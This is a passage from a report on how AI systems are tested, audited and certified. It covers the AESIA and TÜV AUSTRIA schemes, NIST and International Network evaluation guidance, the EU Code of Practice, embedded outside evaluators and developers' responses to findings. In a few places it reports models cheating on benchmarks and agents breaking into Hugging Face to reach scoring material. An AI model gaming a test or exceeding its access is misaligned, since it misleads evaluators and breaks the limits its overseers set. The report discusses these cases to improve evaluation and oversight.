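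The test is easy to run and repeat, but it needs additions. A random change can alter the meaning of a complaint, for example by removing the word "not", and a different answer may then be correct, so people would have to check at least the versions that changed the result. Random changes are also a poor substitute for deliberate ones, since someone who wants a complaint dismissed would look for wording that achieves this. The provider also has to measure accuracy, because a system that classifies every complaint as genuine would pass the test.

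AESIA acknowledges another limitation, that such tests are local. An image classifier that still recognises a car in a picture rotated by five degrees may fail on a different car. The guide recommends making local tests as extensive as possible, but this helps only if the examples cover the conditions of use. Testing 10,000 variations of complaints about theft would reveal little about how the system handles complaints of domestic violence.

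### TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme and the problem of defining the domain

TÜV AUSTRIA's audit scheme, described by Schweighofer and colleagues, starts with that problem of coverage. The company began developing it in 2019 with a university institute in Linz and has used it to audit systems already in production. It is an industry proposal that aims to turn the AI Act's general duties into criteria that an auditor can test. Its central part has three requirements:

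1. The developer gives a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the situations in which people will use the system and how often each occurs.
2. The developer sets minimum performance levels according to the risk.
3. A statistical test on independent samples from that domain shows that the system reaches those levels.

Each requirement depends on the one before it. A system that sorts scratched metal parts might need to be right 90% of the time, while one that stops a press when it detects a worker's hand might need 99.99%. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.99% takes about 30,000 independent samples without an error. But neither percentage has a clear meaning until someone defines which parts or hands the system will encounter.

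The auditors also examine the development team's competence, how it gathered data and how it monitors the system in use. They have found problems including test data that leaked into training, badly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of controls for changes in the data over time. Schweighofer and colleagues don't present these findings as a controlled study, and most of them work for organisations that develop or sell the audits. Still, the problems match those that independent researchers have found.

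The main objection to the scheme is that some domains are hard to define. A factory can count its red and blue parts, but a chatbot's developer has no list of the requests users will make, and the mix of requests changes when new users arrive or someone publishes a new attack on the chatbot. Roads are in between, because a manufacturer can count rainy days but not every strange object that might fall off a lorry. If developers have to supply a precise definition anyway, they may choose one that is easy to sample, and the certificate will then look more precise than the evidence justifies.

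A claim that a system is 95% accurate applies to some set of cases, and it is harder to check if that set is left undefined. A developer who can't define every case the system might face can ask for a certificate covering a smaller set, such as questions about a hospital's opening hours and appointments. The operator can then monitor what patients ask and suspend the certified use if those questions change too much.

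That is a good answer for factory inspection and many medical devices, but a weaker one for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users won't keep to the certified questions. A certificate for appointment questions provides no evidence about what the chatbot will say when a patient asks how many painkillers are safe to take. The operator would have to block such questions, and the filter would need its own evaluation.

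## Proposed practices for evaluating language models and AI agents

No established safety certificate exists for general-purpose language models. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models but doesn't provide for an outside body to certify them as safe. The United States relies on voluntary agreements. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute isn't trying to impose requirements, though best practice could later inform formal standards. For now, guidance on testing these models informs other decisions, such as whether a developer releases a model, a company buys it or an auditor accepts the developer's claims.

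Two documents give most of this guidance. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The second document, which builds on the draft, is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on 23 July that this guidance was complete.

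NIST divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the first two stages in detail but leaves out how to interpret the results.

### Choosing what to measure

In the first stage, evaluators write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. The Network wants them to measure the parts of a skill separately where they can. A model may fail a hacking task because it has little knowledge of hacking, or because it writes its commands in the wrong format. An attacker can fix the format much more easily, so a single score covering both problems would be misleading.

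Evaluators then look for existing tests that match the purpose. A test on which every leading model scores 98% can't show whether a new model is more capable. Scores also need a comparison to be meaningful, since 10% would be impressive on a test where human experts score 8%. The purpose also affects the choice of metric. An employer using a program to screen job applications has to decide whether it is worse to miss strong candidates or to let weak ones through. The Network suggests that worst-case statistics may suit a safety assessment better than an average.

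### Getting a model's best performance

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model can solve more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 12 with the evaluator's first prompt, but 26 after the evaluator clarifies the instructions and lets it reason for longer. The first result would have let the developer skip the safeguards. In a test of a dangerous skill, anything that prevents the model from performing as well as it can lowers its score and makes it look safer.

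Capability elicitation is the search for better prompts and settings. The Network wants evaluators to record every change they try, including those they discard, with the reason for it and its effect. It also wants them to tune on different items from those used for the final score. The record lets readers see how hard the evaluators tried. A score of 12 solved tasks after 50 attempts to improve the prompt is much better evidence of safety than the same score after one attempt, although someone with more time or skill might still get the model to solve more.

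To measure how well a model serves ordinary customers, evaluators should instead use prompts like the ones customers write. When evaluators compare two models, the Network wants them to grade both the same way, but it allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. A model that refuses all 100 tasks in a hacking test scores zero, but that only shows that its refusals work on those prompts. The model may still be very good at hacking if an attacker gets around the refusals.

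### Versions, trial runs and logs

The Network recommends giving each version of a test a number such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Anyone can then trace a result to the exact test that produced it. But which digit changes is a poor guide to how much scores will change. An evaluator could reasonably have labelled the removal of τ-bench's faulty tasks a bug fix, yet it nearly doubled the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five runs. After any change that might affect grading, the evaluator should regrade or rerun older models before comparing them with new ones.

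Small trial runs help avoid wasting a large budget on a broken test. Suppose the grader rejects 40% of answers because of a formatting error, regardless of their content. A model that can solve 30 of the 100 hacking tasks would then score about 18 and stay under the limit. Someone who reads five graded answers has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of these rejections. If the error affects only 1% of answers, the chance falls to about 5%, so the Network recommends alternating small runs with larger ones before the full test.

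Evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model did and how any AI judge graded it. The logs should include the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the exact version of the code, because nobody may be able to reproduce the result without them. Evaluators should also label each log as debugging, tuning or final test. Otherwise, an evaluator who has run the test eight times could report the best run as the final one, perhaps by accident.

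### Cheating and degraded models

Unlike poor elicitation, cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that finds the answers to the hacking tasks online therefore looks more dangerous than it is. But in a test of whether an agent issues refunds correctly, cheating makes the agent look safer than it is, which is the more serious error for a certifier.

NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the draft, built an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. CAISI also advises other evaluators to start by reviewing transcripts. The Network recommends reading transcripts of failed runs and odd outputs in particular. Failed runs are a good place to find misunderstood instructions and unintended refusals. But a successful cheat appears in a run that passed, so evaluators also need to read some of those.

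A model can also do badly because of the server it runs on. The host may have compressed the model to save memory or set up the message format incorrectly. To check for this, the Network suggests running the exploratory items, typically two to five, and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This will reveal a model that produces nonsense, but it is a very weak test for subtler faults. Suppose the developer reports 80% and a faulty server lowers the true score to 60%. On five items, the degraded model gets at least four right 34% of the time, while an unaffected one gets three or fewer right 26% of the time. A hundred items would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the developer's score is inflated, an evaluator who adjusts the set-up until the scores match will get an inflated score too.

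### Checking an AI judge against people

Evaluators who check an AI judge against human grades can also use those grades to correct the judge's results. One method that the Network suggests is prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap grades from a judge with a few human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

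Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of them and accept 66, while the judge accepts 72 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate is six percentage points higher than the human rate on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 70 − 6, or 64%. If the judge and the people disagreed on ten of the 100, the 95% margin of error is about seven points, compared with about nine for the human grades alone.

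The correction uses answers from the system under test, so it avoids the risk of applying error rates measured on a different chatbot. It helps less as disagreements become more common, and it can't correct errors that the people make too.

### Reporting results and planning them in advance

NIST's third stage covers statistics, sharing and claims. According to Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft, it asks evaluators to allow for chance variation between runs and between items, which NIST AI 800-3 later covered in more detail. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account for differences in prompt format or task conditions.

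NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Outsiders could then check the grading. But a transcript contains the question, so an evaluator with secret items would have to withhold the transcripts until it retires those items.

Finally, evaluators should claim only what the test supports, such as "The model solved 12 of these 100 tasks with these settings" rather than "The model can't hack."

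Preregistration, or agreeing on the aims and methods before collecting data, protects against choosing a method because of its result. An evaluator who has committed to a prompt format can't drop it after the model does badly with it. The Network calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary. For AI evaluations, the Network describes a team that reviews and approves its experiments and draft reports before setting up the model.

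Evaluators can preregister a test and still change their methods as they learn, which elicitation requires. They can fix the final test items, the threshold, the analysis and the amount of tuning effort in advance, while leaving the prompts open. Preregistration should probably have a place in the main guidance, since a safety verdict gives people strong reasons to prefer one result.

### What the guidance leaves out

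The Network's document mostly covers what a model can do. It excludes what the model tends to do and whether its safeguards hold, though a safety verdict usually depends on these too.

| Question | Type of evaluation | Covered by the Network's document? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer difficult questions? | Automated capability test | Yes |
| Can an attacker get round its safeguards? | Red-team test | No |
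| How likely is it to behave in a harmful way? | Propensity test | No |
| Can it carry out long tasks with software tools? | Agent test | No, although many of the practices apply |
| Does it help people do more than they could with a web search? | Human uplift study | No |

The document also doesn't explain how to build a new test. It doesn't specify which practices an evaluator with little money should drop first, so two evaluators could both claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work.

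NIST's draft covers AI agents as well as language models, but only in automated benchmarks. NIST has since started on one of the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, invites comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

A further draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to combine different kinds of test. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to design an assessment for its own aims. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on what the organisation wants to measure. A hospital, for example, might combine a benchmark of medical questions with a trial in which nurses use the chatbot for a week.

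NIST wants the framework to suit almost any AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. This flexibility is useful for a hospital deciding what to buy, but a certifier needs different assessors to reach the same verdict. Two assessors could use the framework to design different tests of the same chatbot. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

### Criticism of the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats reliability as an extra. The draft presents the number of runs per item largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They also want evaluators to reword instructions, change data formats, simulate technical faults and ask agents how confident they are.

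One proposal is to set the reliability required of an agent according to how it will be used. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to draft replies that a person checks, but not to send them by itself. Evaluators should also report how serious the failures are, since an average success rate counts a reply in the wrong format the same as a deleted database.

To show why transcripts matter, the researchers describe using a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against rules set in advance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. The researchers therefore want NIST to treat transcripts as essential for judging an agent's safety, not only as a way to reproduce results.

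The researchers are recommending their own framework, but their experiments support running each task more than once. The difficulty is the number of runs required. A test with 500 tasks needs 500 runs if the evaluator does each task once, and 10,000 if the evaluator does each task five times under each of four sets of conditions. An evaluator could do the full set for the final candidate and a much smaller one during development.

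The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends that NIST address evaluations done for certification, since insurers, regulators and credentialing bodies increasingly use the results. This is a fair criticism, because a practice that is optional for a developer comparing two prompts may be essential when an outside party will rely on the result.

NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, and it doesn't appear to have answered these publicly.

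### The EU code and the companies it binds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was finished in July 2025. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign the code to show that their model evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, as the Network notes.

Internal validity means, broadly, that the result is sound for the test as the evaluator ran it. The grader that rejected 40% of answers for their format would fail this requirement. An evaluator would have trouble showing external validity if the model recognised the test, or reproducibility if they didn't record the settings.

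The Code is voluntary, and this chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers, whether or not they sign the Code, to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, and the rest must show it another way. Appendix 3 places no duty on a hospital that buys a chatbot, and it affects outside evaluators only through the companies they test.

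The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Company testing and independent testing

Developers have advantages over outsiders in testing their own models. They can search the training data for test questions, while an outsider who sees only the model's answers has to guess whether it was trained on the questions. They know what changed since the last version and where those changes may have caused problems. They can also start testing earlier, which matters because the AI Security Institute warns that risks are now emerging during development, when outsiders may not have the model.

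Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and argue that this can make their work less rigorous. In tests for dangerous skills, these limits also make the model look safer than it is, because an evaluator with one week and no access to a version without safeguards will probably get less out of the model than the developer's staff could in three months.

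But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking for problems too soon, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Outsiders may also interpret the same events differently. METR, for example, disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. If METR is right that the agents were mainly interested in the scoring, hiding the solutions won't be enough to protect the next test.

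One way to get the advantages of both is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for this, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they publish. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
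2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
4. The company can't retaliate, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on their funding even if their findings are unwelcome.
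5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

The fourth condition matters because the first still allows a company to pay for its own evaluation. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still want the company to hire it again. A common fund that pays evaluators and assigns them to companies would reduce this pressure, although the fund would also need independent management.

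Some signatories have a commercial interest in more outside evaluation, including the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which evaluate models, and a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. All signed in a personal capacity, and several conditions would restrict evaluation firms as well as AI companies. Still, an audit firm's view of how much auditing is necessary deserves as much caution as a developer's.

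The letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to broader outside scrutiny. Access is also only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates. An evaluator with full access will still produce a weak result if they run each task only once and use a judge that nobody has checked.

### Government testing and the promised auditors

In the United States, CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous, but argues that they aren't independent of industry influence and that they focus on national security at the expense of concerns such as privacy.

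The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it said it had finalised on 3 August 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House hadn't released the document or the testing metrics. The government handed over 132 pages after a records request and a lawsuit from Protect Democracy. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but outsiders can't tell whether a pass means anything if the methods are secret too.

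Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

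An auditor checking internal controls could confirm that a company has a safety team, follows its release procedure and keeps its logs, without learning whether its tests detect dangerous behaviour. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the tests, for instance by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the company's evaluation finds it.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

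Even a sound evaluation has little effect if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. It identifies 211 findings of possible safety hazards in identifiable models or developers, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

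The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem without announcing it would count as not responding, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%. But even if companies had fixed half of the 154 findings counted as ignored, 77 of the 179 significant findings (43%) would remain unfixed. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

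One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the paper on access with Charnock and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so these three sources aren't fully independent. The count of public responses is the easiest part of their case for others to check.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A developer might have to answer each significant finding in writing by a set date, and the evaluator would then test the repaired model. The second test would need new prompts, since the developer could otherwise train the model on the ones that exposed the problem.
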